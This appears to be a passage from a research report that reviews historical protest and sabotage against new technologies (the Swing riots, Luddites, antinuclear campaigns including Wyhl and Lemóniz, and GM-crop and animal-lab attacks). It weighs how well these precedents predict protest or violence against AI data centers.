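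The effect was small in absolute terms because riots were rare, but the average parish had 34 neighbors, and in the middle weeks one riot led to about 1.7 more among them a week later. A figure above one means unrest grows by itself, as an epidemic does. Arson, letters and other acts that took only a few people spread about twice as readily as machine-breaking and wage riots, which needed a crowd. A related article, *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021), concludes that economic troubles triggered the riots and that contagion more than tripled the direct effect of changes in local conditions.

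News of the riots spread between neighbors and through fairs. Aidt and colleagues found no sign that coach stops or local newspapers helped, which makes sense because few laborers could read and a tax kept newspapers expensive. Arrests reduced later rioting in the same parish but had no detectable effect on surrounding parishes.

Riots also spread more easily to parishes that had sent more petitions to Parliament on slavery, Catholic rights and electoral reform. Aidt and colleagues treat petitions as a sign of local organizers. This result fits poorly with the simple idea that people riot because they have no lawful way to complain, since these parishes had the most practice at complaining lawfully. But people may learn from failed petitions that lawful complaint is futile.

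The riots ended because rioters in small parishes ran out of targets, spring brought more farm work, and the new government cracked down.

### What machine-breaking was for

Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot." Workers without a union or a strike fund broke machines to stop everyone from working, including strikebreakers. They might equally burn an employer's wool, cloth or barn. Hobsbawm wanted to rescue early labor movements from the condescension of historians who had long treated machine-breaking as a doomed revolt against progress, a meaning the word "Luddite" still carries.

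His best evidence is an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. Knitters were then on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so stopping work was enough to hurt it. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters and had much more control over them. The clerk thought breaking frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms. On this account, the knitters chose between striking and wrecking according to which would work, rather than wrecking out of despair.

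Hobsbawm also lists successes. Miners in Northumberland burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable raise. In 1765 they smashed machines and set coal on fire, and won the right to choose their employer when their yearly contract ended. These examples show that wrecking could work, but he doesn't say how often it failed.

The journalist Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) instead presents the Luddites as skilled workers defending their trade against entrepreneurs who used machines to take it from them. In his view, they objected to who controlled the technology and who was harmed by it, not to technology itself. Hobsbawm's older work supports this view. It describes machine-wreckers in Lancashire who, around 1779, spared spinning machines small enough for a cottage and destroyed those suited only to factories.

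These accounts fit different people. The Nottingham knitters were bargaining, and the machines they broke were ones they had used all their lives. The Yorkshire croppers were defending a trade that the shearing frame could abolish. The charge of futility is stronger in their case, because no wage agreement would have saved them for long. The Swing rioters did both, often on the same day. Calling all of it futile assumes that everyone involved wanted to stop mechanization, when many of them wanted higher wages.

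If riot was an ordinary part of bargaining, the Luddites are only partly a case of workers turning to violence after their petitions failed and peaceful channels closed. The knitters were breaking frames and lobbying for a bill in the same year.

### What the rioters gained and lost

The Nottingham knitters won some higher rates of pay in the winter of 1811 to 1812, but these didn't last, and they never got the law they wanted. Machine shearing spread through Yorkshire over the next few years, and the croppers' craft largely disappeared.

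The Swing rioters were more successful against the machines. Hobsbawm thinks they probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the areas they reached. They sometimes had help. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving machines out in the open for the mob to destroy. So many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property.

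The effect may have lasted. Hobsbawm and the historian George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. That is plausible because the machines saved farmers in the south of England little money, so even a small amount of arson could deter their use. Winter labor was cheap, and a farmer who replaced workers who threshed by hand might then pay for their poor relief through his taxes. The radical writer William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that threshing machines were not profitable, as Griffin recounts.

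However, hundreds of laborers were killed, imprisoned or transported overseas. Wages rose in some parishes, but many farmers later broke the promises they had made to crowds. A royal commission on poor relief examined 410 local accounts of the riots' causes, 300 of which cited low wages and unemployment, according to Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*. In 1834, Parliament responded with a harsher relief system built around the workhouse. It had worried about the cost of relief for years, so the riots were at most one reason for the change.

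### The riots and the Reform Act

The largest political change that followed was the Great Reform Act of 1832, which took seats from nearly empty boroughs, gave them to growing cities and counties, and extended the vote to more property holders. Aidt and Franck asked whether the riots helped bring it about. The timing suited their study because the riots peaked between two general elections, one in the summer of 1830 and one in the spring of 1831, and the second was in effect a referendum on reform.

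For each of England's 244 constituencies, Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers and compared this with the share of seats that pro-reform candidates won in 1831, allowing for past results. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in that share. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect, and the riots didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held too early for them to affect. They infer that voters who saw the violence up close backed limited reform to head off a revolution.

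They attribute about half of the reformers' gain between the two elections to the riots. Their own figures suggest a somewhat smaller share, about 5 points out of nearly 14. Their other methods give much larger estimates, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck 2019), a later study by the same economists, examined how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, when it passed its second reading by a single vote. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on the members, but the study found no influence from rural unrest. Both studies can be right, because the members voting in March had won their seats before the riots peaked, and the 1831 election had not yet taken place. Anyone who cites Swing as proof that riots bring reform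 should cite both studies.

The Swing rioters had not been demanding the vote, and the Reform Act of 1832 did not give it to them. The Whig leaders had wanted limited reform long before the riots. After the Lords rejected their bill, it passed only following a further crisis in 1832, with unrest in the industrial towns. If the riots helped it pass, the main beneficiaries were shopkeepers and other householders with enough property to qualify for the vote.

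### How far the comparison with AI goes

The strongest similarity is in the grievance, because workers in 1811 wanted a say in how employers used machines, as did the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI clauses. But the knitters could not strike legally, as the writers could, and at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. People who lose work to AI today may distrust politicians, but they have unions, courts and the vote, so predictions of violence that ignore these will be too high.

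The research on Swing also suggests that job loss is more worrying when it is sudden and concentrated. Caprettini and Voth note that threshing was the main source of income for much of the rural workforce for months of the year, that the machines created no new skilled jobs, and that more recent technologies have mostly displaced smaller groups more gradually. AI could be an exception. If it eliminated one large occupation within a few years, in towns with little other work, the result would be closer to Kent in 1830 than if it eliminated the same number of office jobs across the country. Voth told the American Economic Association that support for displaced workers matters whether threshing machines or robots replace them.

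The target is different, however. A knitter worked at the frame he broke, and breaking it hurt the employer who had cut his pay. A truck driver who loses his job to software has no such machine within reach, since the data center might be a thousand miles away and serve millions of unrelated customers. None of the five attacks in the strict count is known to be the work of somebody who lost a job to AI. The attackers seem to have been anarchists, opponents of particular buildings and people with wider political aims. This makes the Luddites a poor guide to who attacks AI now, though displaced workers might attack it later.

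Machine-breakers also acted in groups, usually with their neighbors' sympathy. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small employers must have known who had broken their frames. A group with that much local support could restrain its members as well as protect them, whereas a lone attacker has no group to restrain him.

How fast unrest would spread today is harder to judge. The Swing riots spread at about walking pace, and the authorities still took months to contain them. Aidt and colleagues note that news of unrest now reaches most people almost at once and that riots typically spread within a day or two, so their finding that newspapers made no difference in 1830 has little bearing on social media. Small acts spread more easily than large ones, and that pattern seems more likely to carry over, since it depends on how many people an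 act requires and not on how they hear about it.

Finally, AI developers have a stronger economic incentive to persist than farmers did. Farmers could give up threshing machines at little cost, and some seem to have been glad of the excuse. AI companies expect enormous profits and can move their work to another site, so damage that would have ended a machine's use in a Wiltshire village might only increase a developer's spending on security.

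## Protest against nuclear power

Protest against nuclear power is the closest precedent for a mass movement against AI data centers. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which compares the United States, France and West Germany, suggests that no earlier technology had met such widespread and tenacious opposition. The conflict peaked in the 1970s and early 1980s, when many governments wanted reactors to replace imported oil.

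### An occupation at Wyhl

In early 1975, residents of Wyhl, a village in the wine country of southwestern Germany, voted by 55 to 43 percent to sell land for a reactor to the utility Badenwerk. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, residents complained that they had received letters threatening expropriation if they voted no. Badenwerk then obtained a partial construction license. In response, 3,000 people met in nearby Weisweil, and four municipalities in the area decided to go to court.

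On February 18, when construction had just begun, about 300 local people, mostly middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked onto the site. Within an hour they had shut down every machine, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Police cleared the site two days later, but a much larger crowd soon retook it. French protesters came from across the Rhine. The historian Tompkins writes that activists there saw joint protest as French-German reconciliation "from below."

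The occupation lasted until the autumn, when the state government agreed to negotiate. A court revoked the license in 1977 and a higher court restored it in 1982. The next year the state's premier said the region could do without the plant for the time being, and Badenwerk never built it.

The occupation, the lawsuits and slower growth in electricity demand all contributed, and it is hard to say which was decisive. But without the occupation, Badenwerk would probably have spent too much on the reactor by 1983 to abandon it.

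### Escalation at Brokdorf

Activists found it difficult to repeat the "Model Wyhl" occupation elsewhere. The best-known attempt was at Brokdorf, a farming and fishing area on the Elbe northwest of Hamburg. Opponents there had reason to feel ignored. *West German Protest*, published in the American anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, reports that 75 percent of residents had voted against the plant and 20,000 had signed a petition. The official hearings also frustrated them. A newspaper commentary reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Constitutional Implications of the Campaign against Nuclear Power* (1976) describes how residents spoke on one day and the experts they had invited testified on another. Officials could then treat the residents as ignorant and the experts as outsiders.

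Construction began in October 1976 behind heavy fortifications, and in November demonstrators and police fought at the fence. Courts then halted construction until 1981, so opponents still had some legal recourse.

When work was about to resume, opponents called a demonstration for February 28, 1981. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Brokdorf Decision* (1985), the authorities expected about 50,000 people, some of them intending violence, and banned the protest five days beforehand. People came anyway. NZPA-Reuter's *50,000 protest against N-plant* reported that the government had brought in about 15,000 men, and that a two-hour running battle injured about 80 demonstrators and 37 police officers. Local officials said the violence was less than they had feared. Four years later, the court ruled that peaceful demonstrators keep their right to assemble even when a minority may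 riot.

Brokdorf started up in October 1986. The protesters had delayed it by several years but had not stopped it.

### A death and a rocket attack at Creys-Malville

Superphénix, the French reactor at Creys-Malville, was a fast breeder, designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it used. On July 31, 1977, tens of thousands of people marched toward the site in heavy rain. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Memento Malville*, a history sympathetic to the movement, counts 60,000 demonstrators, 5,000 gendarmes and 2,500 blast grenades. One grenade killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher. Two other people lost limbs, and about a hundred were injured. Pastural recalled in *Twentieth anniversary of the death of Vital Michalon* that the authorities first said Michalon had died of a heart attack.

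The organizers had known they might lose control. In *Dès le 30 Juillet à Morestel*, Ravenel (1977) wrote that they believed they controlled three of the four starting points, but they kept to the plan to converge on the site even though a police barrier was certain to block the way.

Some activists date the decline of the French movement from that day. *Peoples' movements and protests*, another movement history, argues that the local community refused to support the march and that confidence never recovered. These accounts probably give one day too much weight. Protest at Plogoff in Brittany was later strong enough that in 1981 President Mitterrand's new Socialist government canceled the reactors planned there. The same government then continued most of the nuclear program, and opponents who had counted on the Socialists largely gave up.

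On January 18, 1982, someone fired five rockets at France's Superphénix reactor, which was still under construction. Police said that nobody was hurt and damage was limited, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rockets fired at site of A-plant in France*. Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982) reported an anonymous caller's claims that the attacker had taken care not to injure staff and that the damage would cause long delays. In 2003 Chaïm Nissim, who had served as a Green member of Geneva's cantonal parliament after the attack, said he was responsible.

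Superphénix opened in the mid-1980s, and a government that included the Greens decided to close it in 1997. By then there were many other reasons to close it. *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* (Schneider, 2009) blames high costs, technical faults, and uranium prices so low that there was much less reason to breed fuel. It also says that massive opposition made the reactor's poor performance worse.

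### Open and closed political systems

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, tried to explain why similar movements behaved differently in different countries. He asked how easily new demands could enter policymaking. A political system is open if it has many parties, a legislature that can act independently of the executive, and ministries that deal with a wide range of interest groups. It is closed if a small circle of officials and established interests makes the decisions.

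He also asked how well a government could carry out its decisions. A government can do this well where the state is centralized and has a lot of control over industry, but poorly where power is dispersed and independent courts can intervene.

Kitschelt expected opponents in open political systems to work through parties, hearings and lawsuits, and those in closed systems to turn to confrontation. He expected a strong government to change course if it was open to critics and to press on if it was not. Weak governments would end up in stalemate, because opponents could obstruct a program but not replace it.

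| Country | Access for critics | Capacity to carry out policy | Main tactics | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Party politics, referendum | Cap on reactors and a planned phaseout |
| United States | Open | Weak | Lobbying, lawsuits, licensing hearings | Delay and stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | Demonstrations, confrontation | Program largely on schedule |
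| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation and lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |

The four countries fit the predictions well, but four cases are few for a theory with two variables. The theory also cannot explain why opponents won at Wyhl and lost at Brokdorf, since both are in the same country. Kitschelt accepted that local conditions, such as secretive decision-making and payments to host communities, were better predictors of the early conflicts. An open system also did not rule out lawbreaking. In 1977, police in New Hampshire arrested more than 1,400 people who had nonviolently occupied the Seabrook plant site.

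Kitschelt noted that the student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. He took this as support for his theory. It might equally mean that activists learned their tactics from the previous generation, whatever the political system was like by then.

Dependence on imported energy may partly explain why some governments disregarded protesters. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* found that this dependence mattered, but France and West Germany both relied heavily on imports and their disputes went in very different directions.

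Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested the idea on 18 countries. He scored each country's openness on six features, including federalism, referendums and judicial review, and compared the score with the share of its planned reactors that opponents might have prevented before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Openness had no significant relationship with success across all 18 countries, but the relationship appeared when he excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had never introduced nuclear power.

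Kolb argues that a government with no reactors has little money to lose and can drop its plans for nuclear power to avoid a fight. Once it has invested heavily, opponents can only obstruct, and for that they need courts, federal states or other points of access. Timing would therefore matter for AI too, since companies have already spent enormous sums on data centers.

### Protest waves that split

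Kitschelt assigns each movement one typical set of tactics, but tactics also change over time. Koopmans (1995) analyzed more than 3,000 West German protest events between 1965 and 1989, from many movements including the antinuclear one. Koopmans (1993) had earlier argued in *The Dynamics of Protest Waves* that waves of protest tend to end by splitting into an institutional wing and a violent one.

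Protesters can get attention through novelty, numbers or militancy. A wave of protest often starts with a small group using a disruptive tactic that the authorities have not learned to handle. Once the novelty wears off, organizers try to bring out larger crowds, which means keeping the protests moderate. But large crowds are hard to sustain. Parties and professional organizations absorb many of the moderates, while people who distrust compromise turn to militancy to make up for their smaller numbers. Police then concentrate on the militants, and the violence drives more moderates away. Violence can therefore become a larger part of protest while the movement is shrinking.

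West Germany's antinuclear movement roughly followed this course. The occupation of Wyhl was a new tactic, and mass demonstrations came next. Opposition to nuclear plants also helped create the Greens, as Rorotoko's *Protest Politics in Germany* (2009) notes. By the 1980s some opponents sat in parliament for the party, while others were sabotaging electricity pylons. The timing doesn't fit exactly, because the first fighting at Brokdorf came less than two years after Wyhl, while the movement was still growing.

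A political system can make the split worse. *Dealing with Violent Protest in West Germany and the Netherlands* (Pekelder, 2021) compares left-wing violence in the two countries and concludes that West Germany lacked ways to integrate protesters into politics, which encouraged a radicalization that the Netherlands avoided. If protest against AI follows the same pattern, the risk of violence could rise after a mass movement has won concessions and most of its members have left.

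### Whether protest stopped reactors

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the antinuclear protests reported in one national newspaper per country from 1975 to 1989, using the highest reported crowd size for each. The table shows their totals alongside the share of electricity each country planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power and the share it actually got in 1988.

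| Country | Planned share | Actual share | Protest participants per million people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 68% | 70% | 9,000 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | 24,000 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 26,000 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 15,000 |

The country with the most protest did not make the largest cut in nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak think moderate success sustains a movement best. French protesters gave up because they kept losing. Dutch protesters quickly blocked new plants, then found it much harder to close the two already running.

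Public opinion also seems to have followed policy outcomes more than it caused them. In 1978, opponents of nuclear power slightly outnumbered supporters in France, while supporters were slightly ahead in Denmark. By 1987, after France had built its reactors and Denmark had dropped its plans, supporters led by 3 percentage points in France and opponents led by 49 in Denmark. The Chernobyl accident happened between those years, but it probably doesn't explain the divergence by itself, since both countries were exposed to the same event.

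Kolb objects that the 1974 plans are a poor baseline, because several countries expanded their programs after the oil crisis. He instead measures cuts against the number of reactors each country actually intended to build. By that measure, countries with stronger protests did not tend to make larger cuts. Success was most closely associated with divisions among political leaders, and hostile public opinion also mattered. Even this measure seems to count a reactor as prevented if the utility dropped it for lack of customers.

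That problem is serious in the United States. Growth in electricity demand fell sharply after 1973, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they were canceling more reactors than they ordered. In Britain, where the antinuclear movement was very weak, the nuclear program shrank mainly because of the industry's own troubles.

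Protest can itself raise costs, though, so the two causes are not separate. A lawsuit that delays a half-built reactor by two years adds two years of interest, even if the opponents eventually lose. They usually did lose, and Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear license.

Reactor cancellations can also lead to protest. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that the cancellation of an American reactor was associated with an upsurge in antinuclear protest, because activists felt emboldened and stayed mobilized after the threat had receded. Someone who looked only at the correlation between protest and cancellations might therefore overestimate how many cancellations protest caused.

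Accidents did not reliably cause protest either. After Chernobyl, protest surged in West Germany, where a campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month earlier. Protest did not increase in the Netherlands, partly because the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors. Official advice also differed between countries. On the German side of one Rhine bridge, officials told children not to play on the grass, while authorities on the French side said the local lettuces were harmless. A disaster involving AI might likewise cause widespread protest in one country and little in another.

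Protest probably stopped some plants, including Wyhl and Plogoff, and helped keep nuclear power out of a few countries that had not yet begun using it. Austria had already finished its first plant when voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Protest did much less to shrink programs that a united government was determined to complete. Having fewer reactors did not necessarily make people safer, since the fuels burned instead also cause deaths.

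### The killings at Lemóniz

Lemóniz is the case most often cited as evidence that violence can stop a technology. In 1972, while Spain was still a dictatorship, the utility Iberduero began building two reactors there, on the Basque coast near Bilbao. A large peaceful movement already opposed the plant when ETA, an armed group fighting for Basque independence, joined the conflict. More than 100,000 people marched toward the plant in March 1978.

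Five days after the march, an ETA bomb at the plant killed two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro. Fundación Disenso (2025), a foundation linked to Spain's right-wing Vox party, lists the deaths that followed. In June 1979 a civil guard shot dead Gladys del Estal, an activist at an antinuclear demonstration in Tudela, and ten days later another bomb killed a worker, Ángel Baños. On January 29, 1981, ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, gave Iberduero a week to demolish the plant, and then murdered him. On May 5, 1982, ETA murdered Ángel Pascual Múgica, who had taken over the project.

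These murders interrupted construction. Iberduero suspended work after Ryan's death, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that employees had abandoned their jobs under threat. The Basque government took over management in 1982, but the plant never opened. In 1984 Spain's Socialist government included it in a national moratorium on new reactors.

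There is a good case that Lemóniz would have failed even without ETA. According to Eusko Ikaskuntza's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*, an entry in a Basque encyclopedia, opponents stopped two other projects, at Deba and Ea, in 1975 and 1976, before ETA killed anyone over nuclear power. Spanish utilities were deep in debt and had overestimated demand. The moratorium also ended work at Valdecaballeros, in western Spain, where there had been no such killings.

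But Deba and Ea were only plans, whereas Lemóniz was nearly finished and had cost about $1.5 billion. Spain let several other reactors in the late stages of construction open in the 1980s. Without ETA's violence, the first reactor at Lemóniz would therefore probably have opened too, though the moratorium might well have stopped the second anyway. The violence might not have been enough to stop the first reactor in a country that still wanted more nuclear power.

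Little of this would transfer to AI. ETA was an established armed organization with real popular support in a new and fragile democracy. Serious attacks on nuclear staff elsewhere were rare, although Italian anarchists shot and wounded the executive Roberto Adinolfi in 2012. An AI company could also move its work to another region more easily than Iberduero could.

The violence killed five employees and did not win ETA an independent state. Ryan's murder set off the first general strike against ETA and embittered the plant's nonviolent opponents, who had been gaining support. In March 1980, 233 elected officials from 101 Basque municipalities had met in Bilbao to demand a halt to construction. ETA kidnapped Ryan ten months later, so nobody can know whether those officials would have stopped construction on their own.

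## Sabotage of genetically modified crops and animal laboratories

Unlike opponents of nuclear power, who mostly fought over construction sites, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops and animal testing attacked research. For decades they pulled up experimental plants, burned laboratories and frightened scientists, but they killed almost nobody.

### Crop trials in Britain and France

GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example to make them tolerate a weedkiller. Researchers test them in outdoor field trials before companies sell them. In 1997, activists in Britain and France began campaigns to destroy these trials. Doherty and Hayes (2011), in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*, cite reports of damage to 40 small British trial sites by the end of 1998 and another 70 in 1999. The British government then started a program of larger trials on farms,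 which ended in 2003. Activists claimed to have destroyed or damaged 91 of its 476 trials.

The French campaign did more damage. In 2003 it gained a national organization, the Faucheurs volontaires ("volunteer reapers"), and some 7,000 people have formally registered with it. From 2004 to 2007 activists destroyed about half of the country's field trials each year. Limagrain, a French biotechnology company, then moved its trials out of Europe.

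British activists usually worked secretly at night, while the French mostly pulled up crops in public and accepted responsibility, which made their sabotage civil disobedience as well. Both countries had centralized governments that favored GM crops, and Doherty and Hayes think this helps explain why activists in both turned to direct action, much as Kitschelt's theory would predict. It can't explain why their methods differed so much, which Doherty and Hayes attribute to activist traditions. French activists wanted to look like responsible citizens doing a public duty, while the British combined an anarchist skepticism about the law with a deliberately playful style.

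They also say that crop destruction was much rarer in decentralized countries such as Germany. But *Field Trials Destroyed in Germany* (2011), from ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, reports that activists destroyed around half of all German field trials in 2009. The two claims could both be true if Germany had few trials to attack.

Consulting opponents did not always protect a trial. At Colmar in eastern France, a public research institute ran a trial of GM grapevines, guided by a local group that included opponents of GM crops. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines anyway. Only one of them was a winegrower, according to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, an account of the project.

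Activists attacked public research as well as corporate research. By July 2010 Marcel Kuntz, a French research director, had listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic or government research on GM organisms in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). Kuntz, who later published *Destruction of public and governmental experiments of GMO in Europe* (2012), left out company trials, so his list is much shorter than the British and French totals. Most of the listed experiments were field tests of safety, so the activists were destroying some of the evidence about the harms they feared.

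### A jury in Norwich and a rice field in the Philippines

On July 26, 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists led by Lord Melchett, the group's executive director in Britain, cut down part of a field trial of GM maize on a farm in Norfolk, England. English law lets people damage property if they have a "lawful excuse," such as protecting other property. Greenpeace (2000) said the aim was to prevent genetic contamination of the environment. One jury failed to agree on the charge of criminal damage, and in September 2000 a second jury acquitted all 28 after deliberating for five hours.

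The verdict shows that a jury could sympathize with people who openly admitted to sabotage. However, an agricultural lawyer quoted in FWi's *GM acquittal sets no precedent* (2000) pointed out that another jury could decide a similar case differently. The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* therefore overstated the verdict's legal effect when it said that the verdict appeared to clear the way for more attacks.

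Protesters also acted openly when they destroyed a Golden Rice trial in the Philippines. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and its developers hope it will reduce vitamin A deficiency, which is common among poor children. On August 8, 2013, protesters forced their way into a government compound at Pili and uprooted the plants. Barrameda (2013), in *300 militants destroy GMO rice samples in DA office*, reported that there were at least 300 protesters and that officials were preparing to talk with their leaders at the time.

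The two sides disagreed about who the protesters were. GRAIN's *GM crops are no solution to malnutrition!* (2013), a statement by groups that supported the action, described more than 400 farmers, church people, students and others trying to keep GM rice from contaminating Asia's main food crop. PhilRice, the Philippine rice research institute, replied that real farmers would never do such a thing to a crop, and added that nobody had been badly hurt.

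The damage to the research was small. According to ISAAA's *NAST Philippines' Statement on the Golden Rice Multiloc Trial Destruction* (2013), the destroyed trial was one of 13, and researchers had already finished nine. IRRI (2013), the international institute developing the rice, said it would carry on.

### The Earth and Animal Liberation Fronts

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) began in Britain in 1976, and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) followed in the early 1990s. Neither has leaders or a membership list. Small groups choose their own targets and claim responsibility for the damage under one name or the other.

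The ELF set fires at two American universities over genetic engineering. On New Year's Eve 1999, arsonists burned offices at Michigan State University that housed a program to develop GM crops for poor countries. In May 2001, others burned a horticulture center at the University of Washington because they believed that one of its researchers, Toby Bradshaw, was genetically engineering poplars. His trees were mostly conventional hybrids, and the fire destroyed the work of colleagues who had nothing to do with them. Biofortified's *GMO crops vandalized in Oregon* (2013) also lists vandalized American wheat hybrids that were not genetically modified.

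These fires were unusual for the ELF, which far more often burned new houses and car dealerships. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the ELF and ALF in the United States between 1995 and 2010. Its percentages imply about four ELF attacks and 23 ALF attacks on universities, including attacks on individual professors.

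A few people did much of the damage. Courts convicted only 59 people for these attacks, seven of whom were linked to at least seven offenses each. Records showed that about 6 percent of offenders had attended the movement's protests. The true share is probably higher, because people rarely record who attends a demonstration, but the figure is a further reason not to look for arsonists among protesters.

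### The campaign against Huntingdon

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff abusing animals, and in November 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close it down. Some supporters protested lawfully, while others vandalized employees' homes and cars. In 2001 attackers beat the managing director, Brian Cass, outside his house.

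SHAC then turned to the businesses that Huntingdon depended on. Understanding Animal Research, a body that supports animal research, reports in *UK extremist groups* that activists told suppliers of almost anything, including catering and childcare, to drop the company "or face the consequences." RUSI's *Best-laid plans* calls this "indirect targeting" and lists shareholders, insurers and bankers among the victims. A caterer has no stake in animal testing and little reason to endure threats to keep one customer.

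The campaign against Huntingdon nearly succeeded in January 2001, when the Royal Bank of Scotland refused to renew a £22 million loan and left the company a couple of days from bankruptcy, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). An anonymous investor rescued it. HSBC refused to handle the company's shares that year after threats, and the head of an association of 112 medical research charities told Nature Medicine that the charities were no longer confident of the bank's support. Huntingdon soon began moving its ownership and share listing to the United States.

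The British government eventually helped Huntingdon replace the services that businesses had withdrawn. The trade department arranged banking, and the government provided insurance after the broker Marsh pulled out following demonstrations at its offices. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* noted that the government had never before insured a commercial company, apart from special cover for terrorism. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that the aim was to protect Huntingdon from "criminal intimidation and assault," Times Higher Education reported.

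SHAC gave up its campaign after 15 years, with Huntingdon still in business. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* reported that courts had jailed dozens of activists and that the campaigners blamed an "onslaught of government repression."

### How many attacks, and how many people hurt

*Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) covers 1,069 criminal incidents in the United States from 1970 to 2007 and classifies 17 percent of them as terrorist. It uses the definition in the Global Terrorism Database, a large academic record of attacks. Under that definition, a terrorist act is an intentional act or threat of violence by people who are not acting for a state. The act must also meet at least two of three conditions: it has a political, economic,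 religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce or to send a message to a wider audience; or it breaches humanitarian law.

Two years earlier, however, Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, had applied the same database's criteria to 1,056 incidents from the same period and classified 59 percent as terrorist. The difficulty was deciding when property damage counts as violence. Carson included any extensive or irreversible damage, even the release of captive animals. The political scientists Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde, in Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), count an act as terrorism only if it makes people fear for their physical safety, and they put the share below 10 percent.

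The number of people hurt depends much less on definitions. Carson and colleagues conclude that the attacks overwhelmingly targeted property. Carson's earlier study counted one death and ten injuries in 38 years. The person killed was Hyram Kitchen, dean of the University of Tennessee's veterinary school, who was shot in his driveway in February 1990. There had been threats to kill veterinary deans, but police never charged anyone, so this death may not belong in the count. The most serious injury was in 1987, when a saw at a California mill hit a spike in a log and nearly killed a worker, George Alexander.

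Other counts are similar. Chermak and colleagues found no deaths in the 239 arsons and bombings they studied. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde counted 5,578 criminal actions by animal rights activists worldwide from 2003 to 2010. Two-thirds were vandalism, and none were assassinations. However, they relied on reports to a movement magazine, mostly submitted by the activists themselves, who might not have reported a killing.

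None of these counts would include Claude Lagorce, a French farmer who grew GM maize and killed himself in 2007. According to *The history of GM crops in Italy*, a flyer beside his body announced a demonstration in his field that day, though nobody can know how much the planned demonstration contributed to his death.

### Why so few people died

The movements' rules probably saved lives. The ALF's guidelines require activists to take every precaution against harming any animal, human or not. Loadenthal, a sociologist who openly sympathizes with the movement, said in *Contemporary Questions on Eco-terrorism* (Fletcher Security Review, 2018) that he had compiled more than 27,100 incidents over 38 years. He concluded that activists were trying to cost their opponents money, not to terrify people.

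Activists also changed their rules after Alexander was hurt. Judi Bari, a leader of the radical environmental group Earth First!, said the injury had put her off the group at first. She later worked with loggers and led a public renunciation of tree-spiking.

But the movement had no formal membership, so it could not expel people who ignored the rules. Those who did included the men who beat Cass and whoever firebombed a California researcher's house while his family was inside. The family escaped by ladder, according to GEN (2008).

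The choice of targets helps explain why the attacks caused so few deaths and injuries. Of the incidents that Carson and colleagues collected, 87 percent were attacks on facilities, and a field of maize is usually empty at night. But most attackers also seem to have held back when they confronted a person. About 19 percent of the incidents in Carson's earlier study, or roughly 200, targeted people, and they caused at most one death and ten injuries. Many of these must have been threats or harassment, but Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde's breakdown of the later data still includes 74 assaults.

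The two explanations also overlap, because someone who doesn't want to kill will look for an empty building. If the site has guards, saboteurs may confront people anyway. ISAAA reported that masked attackers used bats and pepper spray on guards at German crop trials in July 2011.

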